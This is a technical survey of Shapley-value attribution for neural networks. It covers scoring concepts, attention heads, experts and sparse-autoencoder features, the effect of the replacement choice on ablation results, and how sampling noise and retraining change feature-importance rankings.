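A filter may not correspond to anything people have a word for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses concepts as players instead. It defines a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers the layer passes on. A concept is more strongly present in an image patch when the patch's activations point more closely in that direction. An algorithm searches for a small set of directions that together preserve the network's predictions, and favours directions whose closest examples resemble one another.

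The value of a set of concepts S is its completeness:

η(S) = (a_S − a_r) / (a − a_r)

Here, a is the network's accuracy and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. To find a_S, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to reconstruct the layer's activations from only the concepts in S, feed the reconstruction to the original network's remaining layers, and measure the accuracy. Each concept's ConceptSHAP score is its Shapley value in this game.

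For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two were negative. The first was blunt condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and scored 0.280. The second was milder complaint, with words such as "not" and "even", and scored 0.306. When Yeh and colleagues added typical phrases from each concept to the test reviews, the first lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, but the second lowered it only to 0.364, despite its higher score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses. Completeness measures accuracy, so a concept's score can differ from its effect on the output in the same way that SAGE differs from mean absolute SHAP.

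### Attention heads and experts

Most language models are transformers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one word position to another, and an MLP, which is a block of ordinary neurons. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input.

Held and Yang (*Shapley Head Pruning*, 2022) calculated Shapley values for the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model they had fine-tuned only on English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a head by setting its output to zero, and measured a coalition's value as accuracy on 512 examples in a given language. They used the shortcuts from Neuron Shapley, but stopped removing heads in each ordering once half were gone.

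Attention heads with negative Shapley scores are considered harmful. Removing these heads, between four and nine per language, raised accuracy on new examples by an average of 1.6 percentage points across 15 languages, while removing random heads usually lowered it. One head had a positive score for Swahili and a negative score for the other 14 languages. Computing the scores took about 100 times as much computation as ranking heads by gradients, but using the gradient ranking to choose which heads to remove left accuracy roughly unchanged.

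*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, by Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), scores larger parts of a network. Mixtral 8x7B has eight blocks called experts in each of its 32 layers, and a router chooses which of them process each word. Dixit and colleagues scored how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer dominated every task. Removing it cut the average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference.

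The arithmetic ranking was then tested on school maths word problems, about 65% of which the full model solved. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much. With the top 40 removed, the model solved none of the problems. This is good evidence for the ranking, because the test problems differed from the sums used to compute it.

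Several papers from 2026 use cheaper or narrower games:

- *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks 1,152 heads from only 200 measurements, each with a random 5% of the heads set to zero. It fits a Lasso to the results, which works only if few heads matter much. The coefficients aren't Shapley values, and the paper calls the additive formula a ranking heuristic.
- *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the credit within a single head among its three inputs, known as queries, keys and values. Three players make only eight coalitions, so the scores are exact.
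- *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses the entropy of the heads' attention patterns as the value, and ignores interactions among more than two heads. Its ranking favours heads whose attention varies a lot, which need not be the heads that make the model accurate.

### Learned features in language models

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, called learned features, are often easier to interpret than neurons.

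*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested whether the effects of learned features are additive. For each prompt, the players were the 16 most active features in one layer. To remove a feature, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations and left the rest unchanged. They measured a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, for 384 of the 65,536 possible coalitions.

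An additive formula fitted to 256 of these coalitions ranked the other 128 almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across three models and six behaviours. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996. When Ma and colleagues instead combined features to steer answers to difficult exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587 for the additive formula and 0.779 with the pair terms.

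The additive formula also fit better when the players were learned features rather than arbitrary directions. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it typically left 2% of the variance unexplained with learned features and 12% with random rotations of them. These results suggest that one score per feature can be a fair summary for a simple behaviour. They don't provide a global ranking, because the 16 players change from prompt to prompt.

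In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) computed global scores for learned features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the features and predict whether a film review is positive, and calculated SHAP values for the probes' outputs. Then they changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The sizes of the SHAP scores and the shifts had a rank correlation of just under 0.3, and the scores' signs didn't predict the direction of the shifts.

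Xie and Al-Moubayed's global score failed to predict direction because chance determined its sign. They used the signed mean of the SHAP values but drew the explained and background samples from the same collection of reviews. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mean absolute SHAP.

Their scores for individual sentences don't have this flaw, but they also predicted the effects of removing features poorly. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the effect of removing it averaged 0.20 for a linear probe and 0.08 for a small neural network. A likely reason is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A probe can pick up information that the rest of the model doesn't use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a similar gap in four models. Among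 the features it selected by the size of their probe coefficients, the coefficients were typically more than 100 times larger than the measured effects of small changes to the features.

### What replaces a missing component

A missing component, like a missing input feature, needs a replacement. The usual choices are zero, the component's mean output, and its output on a different input chosen at random (resampling).

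The choice of replacement for missing components can reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is the sum of two components, a and b, where a is always 5 and b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the input. Let the value of a coalition be how much it reduces the average squared difference from the intact output, compared with having both components missing. With zero as the replacement, a scores 25 and b scores 1, so nearly all the credit goes to a component that carries no information about the input. With the mean, a scores 0 and b scores 1. With resampling, a scores 0 and b scores 2.

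*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the outputs of a small transformer's first-layer attention heads with their means. The squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the heads' outputs hardly depended on the input.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should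 end with "John". Their reference was counterfactual replacement, which swaps in the component's output for the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement | Median share of the damage that remains with the best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 18% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

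For a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage measured by replacing its output with zero comes from the replacement itself rather than from lost information. The best constant is hard to use for Shapley values because it would require a separate search for every coalition.

The top of a ranking may be less sensitive to the choice of replacement output. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked groups of components in GPT-2 Small by their role in recalling facts. The first layer's MLP block came first whether outputs were replaced with zero, the mean or outputs from another prompt.

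The choice of replacement matters most when few components are left. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the components behind a prediction and removed them, and the results differed by at most seven percentage points across the three replacements. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero and 3% with resampling. Zero does better partly because it also turns off the components that oppose the prediction. Shapley's formula gives small coalitions as much total weight as large ones, so Shapley values should be more sensitive to the replacement than a ranking based on removing one component at a time. Neuron Shapley avoids most of these small coalitions by stopping each removal order early.

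Learned features pose less of a problem. Most of them are zero on most inputs, so zero is a value the network often receives.

### Backup heads

Some components matter only when others are removed. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 Small are largely responsible for producing the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the individual effects.

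Removing one head at a time from the intact model therefore underrates both groups. Shapley values avoid this because they include coalitions in which the main heads are missing, but they create a different ambiguity. If either of two heads is enough on its own, the game is the (1 OR 1) example again, and each head gets half the credit even if only one of them contributes to the output in the intact model.

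Gong and colleagues identify backup heads by measuring how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are removed. This method scored 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for removing one head at a time. But the analyst has to know beforehand which heads are the main ones.

### From a score to a mechanism

A ranking identifies which components matter, but it doesn't explain what they compute. To find that out, Ghorbani and Zou had to examine the images that most strongly activated each top filter. One filter that was critical for recognising zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms. Held and Yang plotted which words their top heads connected. A head that ranked highly in every language linked words in one sentence to near-synonyms in the other, while the Swahili head linked related verb endings in the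 example they show. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such plots explain what a head does.

A ranking also leaves out how the components work together. Circuit discovery tries to show this by searching for the connections between components that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the result as "a structured subgraph rather than an isolated component ranking".

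Another approach is to give the components a meaning during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concepts just before its output. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. The concept layer's contributions add up to the score for each possible token, so dividing the credit among them is exact and needs no sampling. On average, the model performs within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the exact division covers only this last step and doesn't explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts are present.

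## How much a ranking changes with the sample

Running SHAP twice on the same trained network can give two different rankings, because most estimators depend on random samples. The software may sample coalitions, it fills in missing features from a background sample, and it averages the scores over an explained sample. If the global score were a plain average, without absolute values, its variance would be roughly

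σₓ²/N + σ_c²/(N·m) + σ_b²/B

where N is the number of explained inputs, m is the number of coalitions per input and B is the number of background rows. The three σ² terms measure how much the result varies with a single input, a single coalition and a single background row. The last term does not contain N, so explaining more inputs can't reduce the noise from the background sample.

### Sampled coalitions

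Noise from sampled coalitions is especially severe in text, where every token is a feature. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a version of BERT, an early language model, trained to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each of 500 reviews, with a different random seed each time, and compared the token rankings. They always replaced missing tokens with the same padding token, so the runs differed only in their coalitions.

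| Coalitions per review | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

Earlier studies typically used between 25 and 2,000 coalitions. With 200 coalitions, two runs on the same review shared only about one of their top five tokens. This is less surprising given that KernelSHAP fits one number per token, so a review of 200 tokens has about as many unknowns as equations. Rankings were less stable for longer texts.

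With 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between runs, the usual measure of error, rounded to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated. When scores are tiny, two lists can have similar values but completely different orders.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one implementation of KernelSHAP, run with few sampled coalitions. They also concern rankings of features within single reviews. In a global ranking, independent errors partly cancel across inputs, although taking absolute values still inflates the scores of unimportant features.

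The ranking changes less with more coalitions per input or a more accurate estimator, such as LeverageSHAP. In the restaurant reviews, permutation sampling with 25 orders reached a rank correlation of 0.84 but took 184 seconds per review.

Yang and colleagues preferred to train a second network on these more stable scores. It returned scores for a new review in less than 50 milliseconds and always gave the same review the same scores. This makes the ranking repeatable but, as with FastSHAP's explainer, not necessarily correct.

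For a sampling estimator, the simplest check is to recompute the global ranking with a new seed. This is especially important when researchers compare retrained networks, because they could otherwise mistake noise from sampling coalitions for a difference between the networks.

### The background sample

Analysts usually use the same background rows for every explained input. An unrepresentative background therefore distorts all the SHAP values in a similar way, and averaging over more inputs doesn't remove the distortion.

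The earlier example of a large but rare effect shows how serious this can be. The output is 0.1·a + 4·b, where a is 1 or −1 with equal probability and b is 1 for one person in a hundred. With the whole population as the background, the mean absolute SHAP is 0.100 for a and 0.079 for b. With only 100 background rows, the score of b depends on how many of them have b = 1:

| Background rows with b = 1 | Score of a | Score of b |
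|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.118 |

So b ranks first whenever the background contains at least two such rows. This happens in 26% of random draws, even if the analyst explains every person in the population. With 1,000 background rows, it happens in about 5%.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of noise in a real network in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022). The network had two hidden layers and used 21 features, such as age and blood pressure, to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die. They used the SHAP package's version of DeepSHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions, and explained the predictions for the same 13,476 patients every time. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes and compared the resulting rankings in pairs.

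They divided each ranking into quarters and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the features in each quarter overlapped between two rankings. The index is the number of features in both versions of a quarter divided by the number in at least one.

| Part of the ranking | 100 background rows | 1,000 background rows |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Second quarter | 0.79 | 0.86 |
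| Third quarter | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A quarter holds about five features, and two sets of five that differ by one feature have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. The figures for the top quarter therefore suggest that its features differed in about three in ten pairs of rankings with 100 rows, and in about two in ten with 1,000. The middle of the ranking was less stable, probably because the scores there are closer together.

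The exact order changed much more. A stricter measure of whether features keep the same neighbours rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, on a scale where identical rankings score 1.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest background that computing time allows, up to the whole training set. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so a trial with 100 rows is enough to estimate how long a larger background would take. They note that SHAP's documentation suggested 100 rows as adequate. In their study, 100 rows were enough to identify most of the top features but not to rank them, although they tested only one small network on one data set.

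Another option is to draw a new background for each explained input, which needs no extra runs of the network. The background errors then differ from input to input and largely average out. In the example with the rare feature, the expected score of b becomes 0.079, which is the correct value.

### The explained sample

Even with exact SHAP values and the whole population as the background, the ranking depends on which inputs the analyst explains. This source of noise is the easiest to measure, because the analyst can estimate it from how much the scores vary across the explained inputs.

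Suppose two features have mean absolute SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.27 over 100 inputs. For each input x, we calculate the difference |φ₁(x)| − |φ₂(x)|. The average difference is 0.03, and suppose the standard deviation is 0.4. The standard error of the average is then

0.4 / √100 = 0.04

which is larger than the difference itself. The z-score is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.11, so the order of the two features is unresolved. If the true difference is 0.03, a new sample of 100 inputs would reverse the order about 23% of the time.

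The number of inputs needed for a z-score of 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, is

N = (1.96 · 0.4 / 0.03)² ≈ 683

If the true difference is 0.03, a new study with 683 inputs has only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because the observed difference will be too small about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 1,400 inputs. If the true difference were half as large, these sample sizes would have to be four times as large.

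Both scores come from the same explained sample, so the calculation uses the difference for each input. If the two features tend to matter for the same inputs, much of the variation cancels in the difference. Separate error bars for the two scores would not reflect this and could make the order look less certain than it is.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, obtained more encouraging results on seven tabular data sets. They compared rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained inputs with a reference ranking from up to 600 inputs. With 50 inputs, the top five features overlapped with the reference top five by at least 92% on average, and the rank correlation was at least 0.96 on every data set.

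However, the study used random forests and tables with few features. Two of the tables had five features or fewer, so the set of top five features couldn't change. The rank correlation can also stay high despite a reversal like the one in the calculation above, since swapping two neighbours in a list of eight features only lowers it from 1 to 0.98. The study is good evidence that 50 inputs can identify the leading features of a simple model, but not that they can reliably order features with similar attributions in a neural network.

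The φ-table's confidence intervals are for the coefficients of its separate regression, not for the SHAP scores, and they don't account for uncertainty in the choice of features.

### Certifying the top of a ranking

The z-test above is suitable for two features chosen in advance. Testing the top of a ranking is harder because the leading feature may rank first partly by chance. With 20 features there are also 190 pairs to compare, and a standard correction for that many tests leaves each one with very little power.

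Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that accounts for how the leader was selected. The test assumes that the leader's true score is no higher than a given rival's, and calculates the probability of a lead at least this large, given that the leader came first. If the runner-up is the only serious rival, this is the same as an ordinary two-sided z-test. In the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.27, the p-value is 0.45 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 683.

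To certify a ranking, the analyst chooses an acceptable error rate α and proceeds as follows:

1. Test whether the first feature scores higher than every other feature.
2. If it passes against all of them, test the second feature against every feature below it.
3. Continue down the ranking and stop at the first failure.

The probability that all the certified ranks are correct is at least 1 − α. Another version certifies the top k features as a set, but not their order. The analyst fixes k in advance and tests each member of the set against each feature outside it.

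Goldwasser and Hooker tested both versions on neural networks trained on five data sets. For each data set, they explained 30 inputs 50 times each, with newly sampled coalitions every time, and counted how often a certified result was wrong. With α set to 5%, 10% and 20%, the highest error rates for any input were 4%, 8% and 12%. These rates are all below α, so the tests met their guarantee and were somewhat conservative.

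They often certified few or no ranks, though. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than a quarter of the inputs had no certified ranks at an α of 5%. Raising α to 20% increased the median number of certified ranks from one to two.

Sampling until the test passes makes a false result more likely, because each repeat of the test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms meant to avoid this problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which allows repeated checks, and certifies a lead only when the data are at least (1 − β)/α times as likely if the leader is really ahead as if it is not, where β is the acceptable rate of missing a true lead. StableSHAP discards the estimates for an undecided pair and computes new ones, using a formula like the one above to choose the number of samples.

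The sequential test was very conservative. It certified the set of the top five features in all ten combinations of data set and α, but certified their order in only one. StableSHAP certified the order in all ten, with error rates of up to 10% when α was 10% and up to 20% when α was 20%. StableSHAP's theoretical guarantee looks less secure, because each new attempt is another chance of error, even with new data. The algorithm limits the number of samples in each new estimate, but not the number of attempts.

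These experiments covered only coalition noise in explanations of single inputs. The same tests can certify a global ranking if each explained input counts as one observation, but they assume that the scores are unbiased and independent. Noise in SHAP values makes mean absolute scores too high, and the scores of two features on the same inputs are usually not independent. When two features have close scores, it is safer to compute accurate SHAP values and test the difference between the features on each input.

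### Confidence intervals for the population

The methods so far describe a given network. Whitehouse and colleagues instead estimate the global SHAP scores of the true regression function, μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x], which gives the average label Y among all cases with features x. Their intervals are useful to someone who wants to know which features matter in the population and regards the network as an approximation to μ₀.

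A plug-in estimate averages the network's SHAP values as if they were those of μ₀. It is biased because errors in the network carry over into the scores. Suppose a feature's true SHAP values have a standard normal distribution, so that its mean squared SHAP is 1, and the network's outputs are all 5% too small. The plug-in estimate then centers on 0.95², or about 0.90, however many inputs the analyst explains. With 10,000 inputs, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.93, which excludes the true value of 1.

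To correct this, Whitehouse and colleagues add two terms to the estimate. For mean squared SHAP, each pair of data points X and X′ contributes

φ̂(X)² + 2·φ̂(X)·[ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α(X′)·[Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

The parts of this expression are:

- φ̂(X)² is the plug-in estimate, where φ̂ is the estimated SHAP value.
- The second term corrects errors in φ̂. Here ψ(X, X′) is the SHAP value that the network gives for X with X′ as the only background row.
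- The third term corrects errors in the network μ̂ by comparing its output with the actual label Y′. The weight α(X′), unrelated to the error rate α above, measures how much an error at X′ changes the global score.

The final estimate averages this expression over all pairs of data points, with each point taking both roles. In the example, the third term adds 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095, which raises the estimate from 0.9025 to 0.9975. The remaining error is 0.05², because the correction cancels the part of the error proportional to the network's own error.

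The correction makes valid confidence intervals possible with realistic networks. The plug-in estimate requires the network's error to shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of data points n grows, which is generally impossible. The corrected estimate mainly requires the errors to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). For 10,000 data points, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1. The network and the other estimated functions must be fitted on data separate from the data used to compute the estimate.

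The weight α(X′) depends on how much more common certain combinations of feature values would be if the features were independent. This ratio can become very large when the features are strongly correlated. The theory generally fails if the marginal value function creates combinations that never occur in real data.

### Why the absolute value needs smoothing

The correction depends on the slope of the global score with respect to a SHAP value u. The slope of u² is 2u, while the slope of |u| is −1 below zero, 1 above zero, and undefined at zero. With |u|, a tiny error in a SHAP value close to zero can therefore reverse the sign of the slope and send the correction in the wrong direction. Many features have no effect for some part of the population, so an analyst can't assume that SHAP values stay away from zero.

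Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |u| with

|u| · tanh(β·|u|)

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1, and β controls the amount of smoothing (it is unrelated to the β of the sequential test). With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 contributes almost exactly 0.5, a value of 0.1 contributes 0.076, and a value of 0.01 contributes only 0.001.

A small β makes the score too low, while a large β brings back the sharp corner. The method therefore increases β with the amount of data, but more slowly than √n. The required rate depends on how the SHAP values cluster around zero. At a suitable rate, the interval is valid for the ordinary mean absolute SHAP, not just the smoothed version.

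The usual normal approximation fails for a feature that is irrelevant everywhere, because its estimated variance goes to zero. Setting a minimum variance keeps the confidence interval valid but can make it wider than necessary for weak features.

### Intervals for conditional scores

Whitehouse and colleagues use only the marginal value function. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, from September 2026, provides intervals for a conditional score that divides the variance of the model's output among the features. The method has to estimate the distribution of the missing features for every coalition it uses, so it fits a copula, a function that describes how features depend on each other separately from how each one varies.

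Sampling introduces another bias. To find the value of a coalition, the method draws B sets of values for the missing features, averages the model's outputs, and squares the difference between this average and the full model's output. Because the difference is squared, random error in the average adds to the measured loss. Over the whole population, this multiplies every feature's score by 1 + 1/B. With 20 draws, all the scores are 5% too high, so the intervals are centred too high, although the ranking doesn't change.

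The remedy is to split the draws into two halves, estimate the difference separately from each half, and multiply the two estimates. Their random errors are independent, so on average the product equals the true squared difference.

A simulation tested the intervals on a linear model with five independent features and 500 data points. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true score between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature, which is consistent with the intended coverage given so few repetitions. But the conditional and marginal value functions are the same when features are independent, so this was an easy test of a method designed for dependent features. If the fitted copula has the wrong form, the interval can be centred on the wrong value. The paper proves an upper bound on this error that shrinks as the fitted copula gets closer to the true one.

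None of these intervals shows how much the ranking would change if the network were retrained. The conditional method treats the prediction function as fixed, and Whitehouse and colleagues describe a population quantity not tied to any particular network. A confidence interval covers variation between retrained networks only if the method explicitly includes it, so a feature's score can be precise for one network yet quite different after retraining.

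## How much a ranking changes when the network is retrained

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, even if they are equally accurate. Each network has its own SHAP values, so the feature rankings can differ even when the values are computed exactly.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

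Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If there are n features and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, the correlation is

1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / [n·(n² − 1)]

It uses the same scale as Kendall's tau, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The other common measure is the Jaccard index of the k highest-ranked features. For two top-five lists, the index is 0.67 if they share four features, 0.43 if they share three, and 0.25 if they share two.

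Spearman correlation and top-five overlap can give opposite impressions of the same two rankings. Suppose there are 47 features, and retraining makes the top five trade places with the next five, so that each of these ten features moves by five ranks. The Spearman correlation is still 0.99, but the top-five overlap is 0. Now suppose the top five keep their ranks, and the other 42 features are reordered at random because their scores are all close to zero. The top-five overlap is 1, but the Spearman correlation averages only 0.29. When there are many unimportant features, the Spearman correlation can therefore hide a complete change in the top features or make a stable top five look unreliable.

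*Average overlap* also accounts for the order within the top k. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) calculates it by averaging the share of features that two lists have in common in the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top k. If two lists have the same top three features but with the first two swapped, the Jaccard index is 1 and the average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

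The order within a group of similar features can also change between training runs even when the full rankings are highly correlated. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across five training runs, each of which leaves out a different fifth of the data. The full rankings had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 on three data sets. Within a block of 7 to 12 closely related features, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66. Part of this drop occurs because a single swap has a larger effect on a shorter list.

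### Twenty retrainings on freight data

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) used records of 5,964 international shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies. Its models predicted whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. The 47 features were the shipment's quantity, value, unit price and weight, plus yes/no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups.

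The study trained six types of model: logistic regression, three neural networks of different sizes, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. For the stability test, it trained each type 20 times, with a new random split into training and test data each time. It then used KernelSHAP to explain 100 test shipments per model and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Comparing every run with every other gave 190 pairs of rankings for each type.

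The top-five overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, so two runs usually shared at least four of their top five features. It averaged only 0.38, or about two or three shared features, for what Balfaqih and Arief call the baseline network, evidently the smallest one, with two hidden units. Two random sets of five would overlap by about 0.06 on average, so the network's top five was unstable but much more consistent than chance.

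Across the full rankings, logistic regression had the highest correlation between runs, at 0.917, while the two tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79, even though their top fives were more stable. Balfaqih and Arief attribute this to the many features with scores near zero, which easily change places.

The figure of 0.38 is probably not typical of neural networks. The two-unit network's accuracy varied more between runs than that of the larger networks (a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9) because training sometimes got stuck in a poor solution. Some of its rankings therefore describe networks that nobody would have chosen to use.

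Each new split also changed the background sample and the shipments being explained, and this added noise probably made all the rankings look less stable. Every type of model used the same splits, so they don't easily explain the gap between the network and the trees. In a different experiment, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counted 37% of feature pairs as unstable when every run used a new split, and 23% when only the training seed changed.

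### A survey of more data sets

Gan and colleagues tested stability on 13 classification and 13 regression data sets. They drew 100 random training sets from each data set, each containing 70% of the data, and trained new models on every training set. Their neural networks had two hidden layers, and they estimated the Shapley values by sampling. They measured the average overlap between the models' ten highest-ranked features.

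On average, Shapley values and the methods designed for neural networks gave the least consistent rankings. Random forests gave the most consistent ones, with either the forest's built-in importance scores or a permutation test. Rankings were generally more consistent for regression than for classification.

Two details make the result for networks hard to interpret. The classification networks went through their training data only twice, so many may have been far from fully trained. Gan and colleagues also obtained global scores by adding up the local ones. If they kept the signs, their ranking has the same weakness as one by signed mean SHAP. The survey is a good reason to check the stability of a network's ranking, but it doesn't establish how unstable mean absolute SHAP is for a well-trained network.

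### Agreement between types of model

In the freight study, different types of model also gave credit to different features:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Features with much of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | destinations and product groups |
| Network, 2 hidden units | 83.3% | destinations and product groups |
| Network, 8 hidden units | 84.4% | destinations and product groups |
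| Network, three layers of 64 units | 85.0% | quantity, price, weight and value |
| Random forest | 86.8% | quantity, price, weight and value |
| Gradient boosting | 86.7% | quantity, price, weight and value |

To compare the types, Balfaqih and Arief averaged each type's scores over its 20 runs. The full rankings for different types had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, but these were high mainly because most of the 47 features received very little credit in all the models. The top-five overlap between pairs of types averaged only 0.44 and ranged from 0.11 to 1.00.

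Averaging over 20 runs removes much of the variation between retrainings, so the remaining disagreement between rankings probably reflects the type of model. The largest network's ranking was closer to those of the tree ensembles than to those of the smaller networks, so knowing that a model is a neural network isn't enough to predict its ranking.

Balfaqih and Arief used a deletion test to check that the rankings described the models and weren't artefacts of the explanation method. They replaced each model's top five features with their training averages and measured how much the predicted probability of air transport changed. The average change was 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 when they replaced five random features. Replacing the top five also reversed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 5.2% for random features.

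The average of a yes/no feature, such as 0.12 for whether a shipment goes to Nigeria, is a value no real shipment has. A repeat of the test therefore used values drawn at random from the training data, and the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. In all 120 combinations of model and training run, deleting the top features by SHAP had a larger effect than any of the 20 random deletions.

They conclude that the rankings disagree because the models really differ. This is plausible, but the deletion test supports it only indirectly. The test shows that each model depends more on its own top-ranked features than on random ones, which is easy to show when most features barely matter. Two models that depended on the same eight features could both pass the test with quite different top fives. A more direct test would delete one model's top features from another model and check whether this had a smaller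 effect than deleting the second model's own top features.

Balfaqih and Arief's KernelSHAP scores for logistic regression also matched the exact values almost perfectly. But logistic regression is an easy case for KernelSHAP because it has no interactions on the log-odds scale. The match confirms that the code works, but it is little evidence about sampling noise in the networks' scores. The consistent division between models that rely more on destinations and models that rely more on the shipment's own attributes is stronger evidence of a real difference.

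*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied the same problem for individual predictions. It made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets, each between the SHAP values of two models that assigned the same label to the same input. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Correlations were generally much lower between different types of model, such as a linear model and a tree ensemble, than within one type.

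Interactions between features are one reason models can rank features differently. A linear model's marginal score for a feature never depends on the other features, while trees and networks can learn that education matters more for people with long experience. More data wouldn't remove this difference, because a linear model can't represent the interaction. However, two models can assign the same yes/no label with very different probabilities, so some of the pairs in this study may not have been close to equivalent.

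Models of the same general type can also rank features differently. Gan and colleagues found that two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a form of logistic regression, assigned the same label about 92% of the time, but the average overlap of their top ten features was only 0.34. The rankings were based on coefficient size, so they involved no sampling of coalitions or background rows.

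### Which part of training matters most

Retraining usually changes several random choices at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and which units dropout randomly switches off during training. For each of five data sets, they trained three groups of 100 networks, varying only one of these choices in each group, and a fourth group in which all three varied. They repeated the experiment with four batch sizes (the number of examples used for each weight update).

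A Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on the same task. Apicella and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the networks whose accuracy was within a margin of the best in their group, trying margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Whenever two of these networks predicted the same class for an input, they measured how many of the networks' most important features matched.

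On the three tabular data sets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of examples or the dropout. Changing everything together had an effect similar to changing the initial weights alone. The differences were smaller on the two image data sets, but these also required a different type of network, so the experiment can't show whether the data or the architecture was responsible.

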